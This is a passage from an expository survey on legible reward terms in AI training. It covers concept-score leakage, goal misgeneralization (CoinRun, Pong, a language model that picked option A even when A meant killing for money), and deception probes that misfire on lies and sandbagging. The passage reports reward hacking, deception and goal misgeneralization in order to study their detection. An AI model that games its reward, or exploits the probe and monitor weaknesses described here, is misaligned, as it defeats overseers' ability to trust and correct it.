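Another kind of model kept extra information about each picture, including the shape of unfamiliar feet. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read the shape from the model's internal numbers with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar feet were 30% to 90% accurate, so the information was in a form they couldn't reliably read.

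**A policy that finds the scorer's mistakes.** Suppose a chatbot answers questions about what dogs can safely eat, and a scorer gives a credit to each answer that it considers accurate. To begin with, 20% of the answers are good. The scorer credits good answers 95% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. Most of the bad answers are obviously bad, such as "dogs love grapes". (Grapes can poison dogs.)

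Training rewards credited answers, including the bad ones that slip through. Perhaps those tend to give precise figures, such as "a 10-kilogram dog can safely eat up to twelve grapes". The chatbot learns to write more like that, until the scorer credits 40% of its bad answers. In this example the chatbot doesn't get any better at giving good ones. Per 1,000 answers, the change looks like this:

| | Before | After |
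|---|---|---|
| Good answers credited | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Bad answers credited | 40 of 800 | 320 of 800 |
| Total credits | 230 | 510 |
| Share of credits that are wrong | 17% | 63% |

In general, if g is the share of good answers, t the rate at which the scorer credits them, and f the rate at which it credits bad ones, then

share of credits that are wrong = (1 − g)f / (gt + (1 − g)f).

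The term is still called "accurate", and its average score has more than doubled, so an overseer watching that score would think training was going well. Retesting the scorer on its original labeled answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the scorer hasn't changed and would still get 95%. But its accuracy on the chatbot's new answers is only 67%.

Real training would probably improve some answers too. If the share of good answers doubled to 40%, 39% of the credits would still be wrong. The section on language-model judges gives measured rates of wrong credit. The overseer's best defense is to keep checking fresh answers. Among 20 credited answers, they would expect to find three or four bad ones before this shift and twelve or thirteen after it. An overseer who knows that grapes are toxic to dogs would be unlikely to miss that increase.

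The scorer for a reward term can change while the term keeps its name. A company may replace the language model behind a judge, or a designer may reword a criterion. A probe that reads the activations of a policy still in training can change in meaning even if nobody edits the probe. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately improved their sycophancy item by rewriting it, but the shared name doesn't make scores from before and after the rewrite comparable. An overseer can detect many such changes by rescoring a fixed set of old responses. That check misses the dog-food problem, because the old responses would keep their old scores.

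### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

The robot classifiers are examples of *concept bottleneck models*, and most of the research on misleading names concerns models of this type. A bottleneck model has two stages. One turns an input, x, into scores for named concepts, ĉ. The other uses only those scores to predict a label, y:

x → ĉ → y

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that identifies a parrot because it detects a pointed beak and red plumage. A legible reward has the same structure, with the reward terms as the concepts and the total reward as the label.

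Concept scores can be *hard* or *soft*. A hard score is yes or no, as when a judge marks a rubric criterion as met or not met. A soft score is a number such as 0.83, usually an estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The safety rules that Mu and colleagues built at OpenAI used such probabilities.

*Leakage* is information in a concept's score that doesn't belong to the concept it is named after. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition for leakage about the label as

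I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

C is the true answer about the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the label. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit of information, and learning something irrelevant provides none. The condition holds when knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the label more than knowing the true answer would. A score can also leak information about another concept, for instance if the score for "polite" partly indicates whether a response is long.

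The best-known demonstration uses handwritten digits. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a bottleneck model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". (Lockhart and colleagues' account gives the digits as 3 and 4.) Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false. Because the concepts never varied, they carried no information about whether a digit was odd, and I(C; Y) was zero. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a model that used only the true concept values would be right 50% of the time.

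The model correctly identified whether a digit was odd or even 69% of the time, which is possible only if the two scores carried at least 0.11 bits of information about it. The researchers had trained the concept stage before the second stage, without any information about which digits were odd or even, so nothing in its training favored including that information in the scores.

A soft score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its score for "is a 4" is likely to be higher. Small differences like this can preserve a lot of information about the shape of each digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the main way the images varied. That dimension alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

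When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler second stage, soft scores gave 67.3% accuracy and hard scores gave 50.5%. Hard scores fixed the problem here, but they don't always. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, made by dividing the images at random. With 100 of these, hard scores gave 78% accuracy at telling odd from even, and soft scores gave 92%. A long list of terms can evidently carry a lot of information that none of their names describe.

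A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of the team's experiments, a model had to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. Knowing the signs of those two would allow 75% accuracy, because they settle the result when they match and leave even odds when they don't. When the researchers trained both stages together, the model exceeded 90%. The scores named after the first two numbers had absorbed information about the third. The model also seemed to rely more on one of the named numbers than the true rule did, so its weights were misleading too.

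A reward term could measure something its name doesn't mention. For example, a reward might have terms for accuracy and clarity and be trained on the choices of people who also like flattery. If the designers train the scorer for each term together with the total score, the clarity score may come to include some flattery, because that helps predict people's choices. An overseer would see a large weight on clarity and approve, but a policy trained on this reward would learn to flatter, and its clarity score would go up.

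This weakens the argument that a bias is less likely to go unnoticed in a restricted list of terms, but doesn't refute it. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment with gender stereotypes, the judges scored responses without learning from the corrupted labels, and little of the bias got through. The digits experiment shows that this separation doesn't always keep a bias out. But its second stage was a neural network that could use subtle patterns in the scores, whereas a weighted sum can use only simple ones.

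### Measuring leakage

Researchers have measured leakage in several ways, mostly in models that classify images. The simplest is to compare a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, using pictures of clothes and concepts such as "tops" that don't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. The true concepts allowed at most 60% accuracy, but a standard bottleneck model reached 91%. When the researchers replaced the model's concept scores with the true values, its accuracy fell to about 60%. This method detects leakage only when it pushes accuracy above the limit, so it could miss a leaking model that also makes many mistakes.

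Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, used a more sensitive measure. They started with the concepts least relevant to the label, added the others one at a time, and compared how well the true answers and the model's scores predicted the label at each step. Leakage is the scores' average advantage, on a scale from 0 to 100%. For a standard model trained on human concept labels, it was 18% on computer-generated shapes, 41% on celebrity faces and 10% on birds. The model's concept scores on the shapes were almost perfectly accurate, which confirms that accurate concepts can still leak.

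Some of the tested models learned their concepts from other AI systems, which is closer to how developers often build legible rewards. Leakage in these models ranged from 42% to 99% on the faces, where the task was to predict gender, but was only 1% or 2% on the birds. AI labels therefore don't always cause more leakage. Low leakage isn't always a good sign either, since one of the models leaked just 6% on the shapes but its predictions were close to random.

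When Skirzyński and colleagues built concept lists automatically, correcting a standard model's concepts made it less accurate, although true information should help. In one case, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after they had corrected every concept. They then ran a test that needs no true answers, rounding each of the model's soft scores to yes or no. This changed none of the model's answers about the robots, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, which showed that the model had been relying on the exact values of the scores. They saw the same drop on two real datasets.

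Anyone could run this test on a legible reward by rounding every term's score and checking how much worse the total predicts people's preferences. A large drop wouldn't prove leakage, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as the difference between a reply that is certainly accurate and one that is probably accurate.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts:

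leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H stands for the uncertainty that remains about the label. They estimate the two quantities by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. On artificial data, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the amount of leakage they had built in. It was less reliable with small or noisy datasets and was occasionally negative, which a real amount of information can't be.

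### Replies to the leakage argument

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. On a bird-identification task with 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model that also used 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the first model's.

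The paper calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the named concepts leave out and the information about each named concept stays in that concept's own representation, so that correcting the concept has the right effect. To encourage this, the bird model's training penalized wrong predictions made after someone had filled in the true concepts. Without this kind of training, some leaky models hardly improved when people corrected their concepts.

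Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights. For each species, about 4.3 of the leaky model's five most important inputs were also among the top five for the model without leakage. Two separately trained models without leakage shared about 4.5. So the leaky model used the named concepts much as the models without leakage did, even though it had hundreds of other inputs available.

This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes a model unreadable, but it is less reassuring about rewards. A bird classifier's inputs aren't optimized to raise its outputs, whereas training pushes a policy toward whatever raises the reward, including anything in the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it legitimate to worry about models exploiting accidental patterns but doesn't try to answer that worry, saying it applies to neural networks in general.

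For rewards, the most useful part of the proposal may be keeping the extra information separate, because an overseer can then at least see how much of a reward comes from the unnamed part. Mu and colleagues' reward already worked a bit like this, since it added the rule scores to the score from an ordinary reward model.

Kalampalikis and colleagues go further with CREAM, a design that lets each concept affect only the labels that the designers have linked it to. On the clothes, this version was right about 57% of the time, below the 60% limit, so it showed no measurable leakage. Adding a separate channel for unnamed information raised accuracy to 92%. They randomly switched this channel off during training to keep the model from depending on it too heavily, and they measured how much of the model's predictive power came from the named concepts. Designers would need to know which concepts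 should affect which labels, and this is easier to specify for clothing than for a quality like helpfulness.

Lockhart and colleagues tried to remove the leak while keeping real uncertainty about the concept. They ran the concept stage many times with random parts of the network switched off, turned each result into a yes or no, and averaged the answers. In the digits experiment, accuracy fell to 50.2%, as it should with the leak removed. On artificial data where uncertainty about the concept did help predict the label, the method scored 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary hard scores. Averaging soft scores in the same way still leaked. These were small networks, and running a large judge many times for each term would take a lot of compute.

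### A reward model with a concept bottleneck

Laguna and colleagues built a reward model with a bottleneck of ten concepts, including honesty, safety, verbosity and readability. The model scores each response on every concept and multiplies the scores by weights that depend on the prompt. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. The "honesty" score therefore roughly reflects GPT-4o's judgments of honesty.

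The design has two features that make leakage more likely. Its concept scores are soft, each with an estimated mean and variance, and the researchers trained it to predict concepts and preferences at the same time. They reported how accurately it predicted both, but didn't test whether the concept scores leaked. An appendix acknowledges the risk and cites Makonnen and colleagues' measure. Sonia Laguna and Julia Vogt are authors of both papers, so they certainly knew about the problem. (The appendix also discusses "information leakage" in a different sense, namely that a newer language model had probably seen the test data during its own training.)

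The researchers had the concept and preference labels that the measure requires, so someone could still run it on their model. A low result would be only modest evidence about rewards in general, because they made the preference labels by combining the ten concept scores. The list of concepts was therefore complete, at least in principle. Real people also choose responses for reasons that aren't on the list, and the experiment with three numbers suggests that named scores leak most when concepts are missing.

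## Why a legible reward may not show what the policy learned

Even if every reward term always measures exactly what it is named for, an overseer can learn from the reward what training will reinforce, but not what the policy has learned, because a different goal may have earned the same reward in every training situation. CoinRun, whose reward had only one term, shows how this can happen.

### The CoinRun experiment

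In CoinRun, a simple platform game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave an agent 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it had to learn general skills rather than one route. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

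The researchers then placed the coin randomly in new levels. The agent still dodged monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had apparently learned to go right. An early version of the work, from 2021, called the problem "objective robustness failure". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization.

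Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for the coin in new places, and larger shares helped more. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers made the coin invisible to estimate how often this happens. Even the agent trained without any misplaced coins missed the coin less often than this estimate implied, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

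Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the misplaced coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

It is harder to tell whether the original agent had learned to head for the wall or just to move right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so "move right" fits its behavior better.

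The agent's training also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

### Several goals that fit one reward

Two goals can match throughout training, as the pharmacy chatbot's two scorers did on every labeled reply. Training scores then can't show which of the two goals a policy pursues. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. However, Langosco and colleagues stress that the existence of a matching wrong goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it.

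Shah and colleagues give an example with three readable weights. An assistant learns to book flights for a woman called Alice by finding weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In one past choice, she took an expensive nonstop night flight over two flights with a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain that choice equally well, although they imply that she likes spending money and flying at night. The table adds an invented choice between two nonstop flights:

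| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: nonstop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: nonstop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: nonstop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights rank the first flight highest in the past choice. In the new choice, the wrong weights rank highest the flight that costs twice as much and leaves at night. Anyone who read the learned weights would be suspicious of a positive weight on cost, but this check works because the assistant's goal consists of three named numbers. The CoinRun agent is a neural network, and reading its reward reveals nothing about its weights.

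We also can't predict from the reward which of the matching goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their maze agents mostly followed shape instead.

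Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and others with two in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a value for each agent and converted these values into probabilities of choosing each object, using the same formula that Gaebler and colleagues used for rankings. Values fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Brown and Young also simulated how training changes the values of colors and shapes. Once fitted to agents with one training stage, the simulation could predict the preferences of agents with two. So an overseer may be able to forecast what a policy will pursue, but they would need to know its training history and which features its network picks up most easily. These were small agents in simple mazes, where the researchers knew every relevant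 feature in advance.

### What a named term tells a tester to vary

Proponents of legible rewards can reasonably reply to CoinRun that testers can use a named term to decide what to vary. If the term is "got the coin", an obvious test is to move the coin and see whether the agent follows it. Putting the coin in random places separates it from the wall, the right-hand edge and anything else that used to be near it, so the tester doesn't need to have thought of "end of level". The reward then falls, which reveals the failure. The results with 2% of levels suggest that the failure can also be easy to fix.

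This works when the change that matters is to the thing named in the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A tester who only moved the chests around could miss this behavior.

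Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure with a reward of +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. Agents could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem. Both reward terms were correct and easy to read, but neither involved shields, and a tester would have found no reason in them to run longer games.

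Someone therefore has to supply the second concept, whether it is "end of level", "keys" or "shields". In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied it, having designed the games to separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this step explicit. It defines the suspected wrong goal as a second reward function, which is never used in training, and scores finished policies with it. This test is useful once someone has guessed what the wrong goal is, because a high score on levels where the two goals conflict is evidence that a policy is competently pursuing the wrong one and hasn't just lost its skills.

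Guessing what to test is harder outside a game. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might keep booking restaurants even though she would rather have a video call. A reward term called "arranges meetings where she prefers" would be correct, but few designers would have thought to test the assistant in a pandemic. Many other features of the world also stay fixed throughout training, and nobody can list them all.

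### Making the policy readable too

Another way to find the second concept is to build the policy itself from named parts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this with Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These choose each action in three stages:

1. They identify the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and color.
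2. They calculate relations between the objects, such as distance, using functions that people can read.
3. They choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers.

The researchers first train a small neural network to choose the actions, then convert it into the tree. SCoBots performed about as well as ordinary neural agents, or better, on all nine Atari games tested.

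One of the games was Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The reward is the points won and lost. When the researchers read the tree of a successful agent, they saw that the agent often chose its moves by comparing its paddle's height with the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

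The researchers then made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents fell to the level of random play. Maps of which pixels mattered to the ordinary agents had looked reassuring, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retrained it, it could play both versions.

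When the opponent is invisible, the agent plays at random rather than competently pursuing another goal, so this test is a slightly awkward example of goal misgeneralization. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a better example, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They take both results as evidence that the pixel maps were misleading.

The Pong case is probably the best evidence that readable concepts can expose a misgeneralized policy, because the researchers didn't already know about the problem. But they found it in the policy's decision tree, and reading the reward would not have revealed it. They were also experts examining their own system.

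The method needs a good list of concepts. Delfosse and colleagues got almost perfect information about the objects from the game's memory, but their list still couldn't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that the functions for calculating relations were fixed in advance and that they assumed a knowledgeable user for the corrections.

An ordinary neural agent may not represent the concept named in its reward. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure what to do. It mostly asked after it had already missed the coin and reached the far wall.

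The researchers then trained two systems to decide when the agent should get help. One received the game screen as input and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible, and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, an overseer who searched that state for the coin would find nothing, even though the coin had been the agent's only source of reward.

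### Letting an algorithm propose the second goal

The company Aligned AI tried to automate the search for the second concept. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come just from the agent avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Someone who saw only the agent's score, under the name "got the coin", might conclude that it had partly learned the right goal.

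ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") explored 50 levels with misplaced coins without receiving any reward. It compared these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from its original training and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One matched going right and the other matched getting the coin. ACE could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and ask which was correct. After training on the hypothesis the person chose, it got the coin 71.70% of the time. A cautious version that did not ask anyone and pursued the average of the two hypotheses got the coin 65.42% of the time.

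ACE gives an overseer an alternative to the intended goal, which a list of reward terms doesn't. The named term is still useful because the overseer needs to know that the goal is the coin to choose between the images. However, ACE needed access to levels where the coin had already moved, so it couldn't have warned anyone before the situation changed. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it generates its hypotheses. One game with two obvious candidate goals is weak evidence that ACE would find the right alternative to a goal like "be helpful".

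### The same failure in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The models trained on 1,266 school math problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The reward had two legible terms, one for using the right format and one for choosing the correct option, which was always A.

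When the researchers shuffled the options in new questions, many of the models kept choosing A. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is bigger than some models that were less affected. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results reveal little about how the leading models of 2026 would respond.

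Some of the models could still do the math. In one example, a model correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A language-model judge found this kind of mismatch in about 66% of the test answers from Qwen2.5-3B, though a stricter check of the numbers found it in only 19%. Such cases fit goal misgeneralization well because the model keeps the ability it needs but doesn't use it to choose the answer.

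An overseer who watched only the training rewards would have seen nothing wrong, since every rewarded answer was correct. Shuffling the options reveals the problem, and the name "correct answer" might prompt someone to try that. The overseer still couldn't tell from the score alone whether the model can't do the problems or always picks A, and would have to count how often it picked each letter or read its reasoning.

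The habit also spread beyond math. Given a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, a small Qwen model chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. The model had evidently learned to prefer the letter A, since a model that preferred killing would also have chosen it as option B. This result comes from a single question, and most of the larger models almost never made the harmful choice.

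### When misgeneralization corrects itself

Steven Byrnes argues that goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself in agents that keep learning. If an agent tries something because of a mistaken goal, the reward for it will be low, and training will make the agent less likely to do it again. He makes exceptions for actions that can't be undone and for situations the agent deliberately avoids and so never learns about.

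A simulation by Shah and colleagues supports both the claim and the first exception. An agent received reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward, and it went on to cut down almost all the trees. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. In another version, trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone. The agent cut them all down, and further learning couldn't bring them back.

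Byrnes's argument applies only if the reward is still changing the policy. The agent that followed the wrong guide between colored spheres could observe its penalties, but it was no longer being trained and kept following the guide. Many systems are also no longer trained after release, and a falling score on a named reward term would then help only if an overseer was watching it.

Continued training can correct a mistaken goal only if the new rewards conflict with it. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training survived a second stage with a different goal. Each second-stage maze contained only the new goal object, so an agent lost no reward by still preferring the old one. Conflict may also need to be frequent. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents to find cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right. The agents kept relying on location until the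 cheese could appear across quite a large area.

Mishra and colleagues tested whether their biased models would correct themselves by training them for 200 more steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered almost completely on math. But in two of the three training runs for the small Qwen model, it still chose A on about 84% of questions about other subjects, and it still chose to kill people for money 70% of the time, down from 84%. More training might have removed the rest of the habit. The researchers warn that a model's math score can recover while the same fault persists on questions the reward never covered.

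## Reward terms read from a model's internals

Training scores couldn't show which goal the CoinRun agent had learned. A probe reads activations, so it might distinguish two policies that do the same thing for different reasons. For example, a chatbot's activations may indicate that a claim is doubtful even when the chatbot states it with complete confidence. Whether an overseer can trust a reward term based on a probe depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

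### From activations to a reward

To train a probe, researchers collect examples that show a concept and examples that don't. They run a model on all of them, record the activations at one layer, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers usually treat as the probability that the concept is present.

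Suppose a toy model has two activations, 2 and −1, and a "deception" probe has weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.73. If the reward gives this score a weight of −0.5, the response loses about 0.37 points. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

Only the choice of examples ties the probe to deception. Fitting uses any difference that helps separate the two groups, so if the deceptive examples also happen to be more informal, the probe may partly detect informality. The same problem arose with the pharmacy chatbot's two scorers, but here nobody can read a list of several thousand weights and see that it stands for the word "doctor".

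The network itself can cause a second problem. Many *neurons*, the single units of a network, are *polysemantic*, which Anthropic (2023) defined as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A probe for cats that relied heavily on this neuron would also respond to some cars. Weighted combinations of neurons, such as the one a probe uses, can be polysemantic too.

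These problems need different remedies. Better examples could stop a probe from detecting informality, even in a network full of polysemantic neurons. Giving every neuron one clear meaning would not fix a probe trained on badly chosen examples.

### What deception probes detect

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a popular recipe for deception probes. A model is instructed to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then given the start of a factual statement, which is the same in both cases. The probe has to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true.

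They tested such probes on ten sets of more realistic responses from the model Gemma 2 9B, some of them deceptive. They measured *AUC*, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. The standard probe averaged 0.689.

On one set, in which the model had a reason to lie about facts it knew, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374. This is below the chance level of 0.5, so the probe tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In situations like these, a deception penalty based on this probe would tend to penalize honesty more than lying.

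In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

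They then tried other instructions, some of which described particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The best single probe for all ten sets raised the average AUC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each set raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. The larger figure is inflated because the researchers picked each probe after seeing the results, but their check showed that it wasn't all luck. The probe that did best on half of a set also ranked first of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

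An overseer wouldn't have the answers in advance, so a fairer test is whether a probe named after a kind of deception detects that kind well. The researchers generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 sets, but it was among the best three on only eight.

The probes were also less varied than their names suggested. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, had scores that correlated at 0.84 or more with one another. An overseer who saw all six rise together might think they had six warnings when they had little more than one. A reward that included all six as separate terms would count much the same thing six times.

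Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of averaging the activations. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The result was almost the same for a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of particular statements. That may be right, but the result also shows that a probe's name can mislead an overseer. All these probes could reasonably be labelled "deception", but what each one measured depended mostly on a sentence or two of instructions that the overseer may never see.

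### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe can also fail when the model's activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three unfamiliar kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained on the new data scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did distinguish honest from deceptive responses, but the original probe relied on the wrong differences.

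Yoo and Skapars then broke the activations down into the 100 directions along which they varied most in the role-playing data. Using labeled examples from each new test, they searched for the directions on which a probe trained only on role-playing would work best. With 8 to 15 directions, such a probe did nearly as well as one trained on the new data. Using the directions that the original probe relied on most worked no better than using the full set, probably because those directions reflected surface features of the role-playing scenarios.

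The next experiment supports the case for legibility. A language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each direction, described the contrast in words, and rated how well it might carry over to other situations. The researchers then trained a new probe on only the 19 directions with the top rating, using no data from the new tests. Its AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading test, closing 78% of the gap to the best selection they had found. On sandbagging, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap.

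So readable descriptions of a probe's ingredients can help improve the probe, even when its name is misleading. Yoo and Skapars used one eight-billion-parameter model and one training set, and they didn't test whether the model itself uses the directions the way the descriptions suggest.

### Rewarding a chatbot for fixing its errors

The most complete test of probes as rewards is the work of Prasad and colleagues on invented facts, or *hallucinations*. They asked the language model Gemma 3 12B for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the individual claims and checked them with a web search. The researchers used these labels to train four probes, which are somewhat more complex than the linear kind because they can weigh different parts of a passage differently:

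1. One finds the claims in an answer.
2. One estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
3. One scores retractions, in which the model withdraws a claim.
4. One scores corrections, in which it replaces the claim with another.

When the second probe flags a claim, the model reconsiders it separately and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it. Training then rewards the retraction or correction:

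reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma model scores the first two factors by reading the text. They are included because the probes don't measure whether a correction is readable or on topic. Multiplying the three factors also avoids the problem in the feverish baby example, where easy points made up for a missed essential. A perfectly readable, relevant correction with a probe score of 0.1 gets 0.1, whereas averaging the factors would give it 0.7.

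During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. But using a frozen copy also gives up the original appeal of probes, because the copy receives only the text. Two policies that write the same words get the same score, even if their reasons differ. A later section covers the dispute over training on a policy's own internals.

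Compared with the original model, hallucinations fell by 58%. That figure describes a whole system, in which the probes kept checking answers after training and picked the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. Prasad and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained policy inventing less in its ordinary answers.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
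- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

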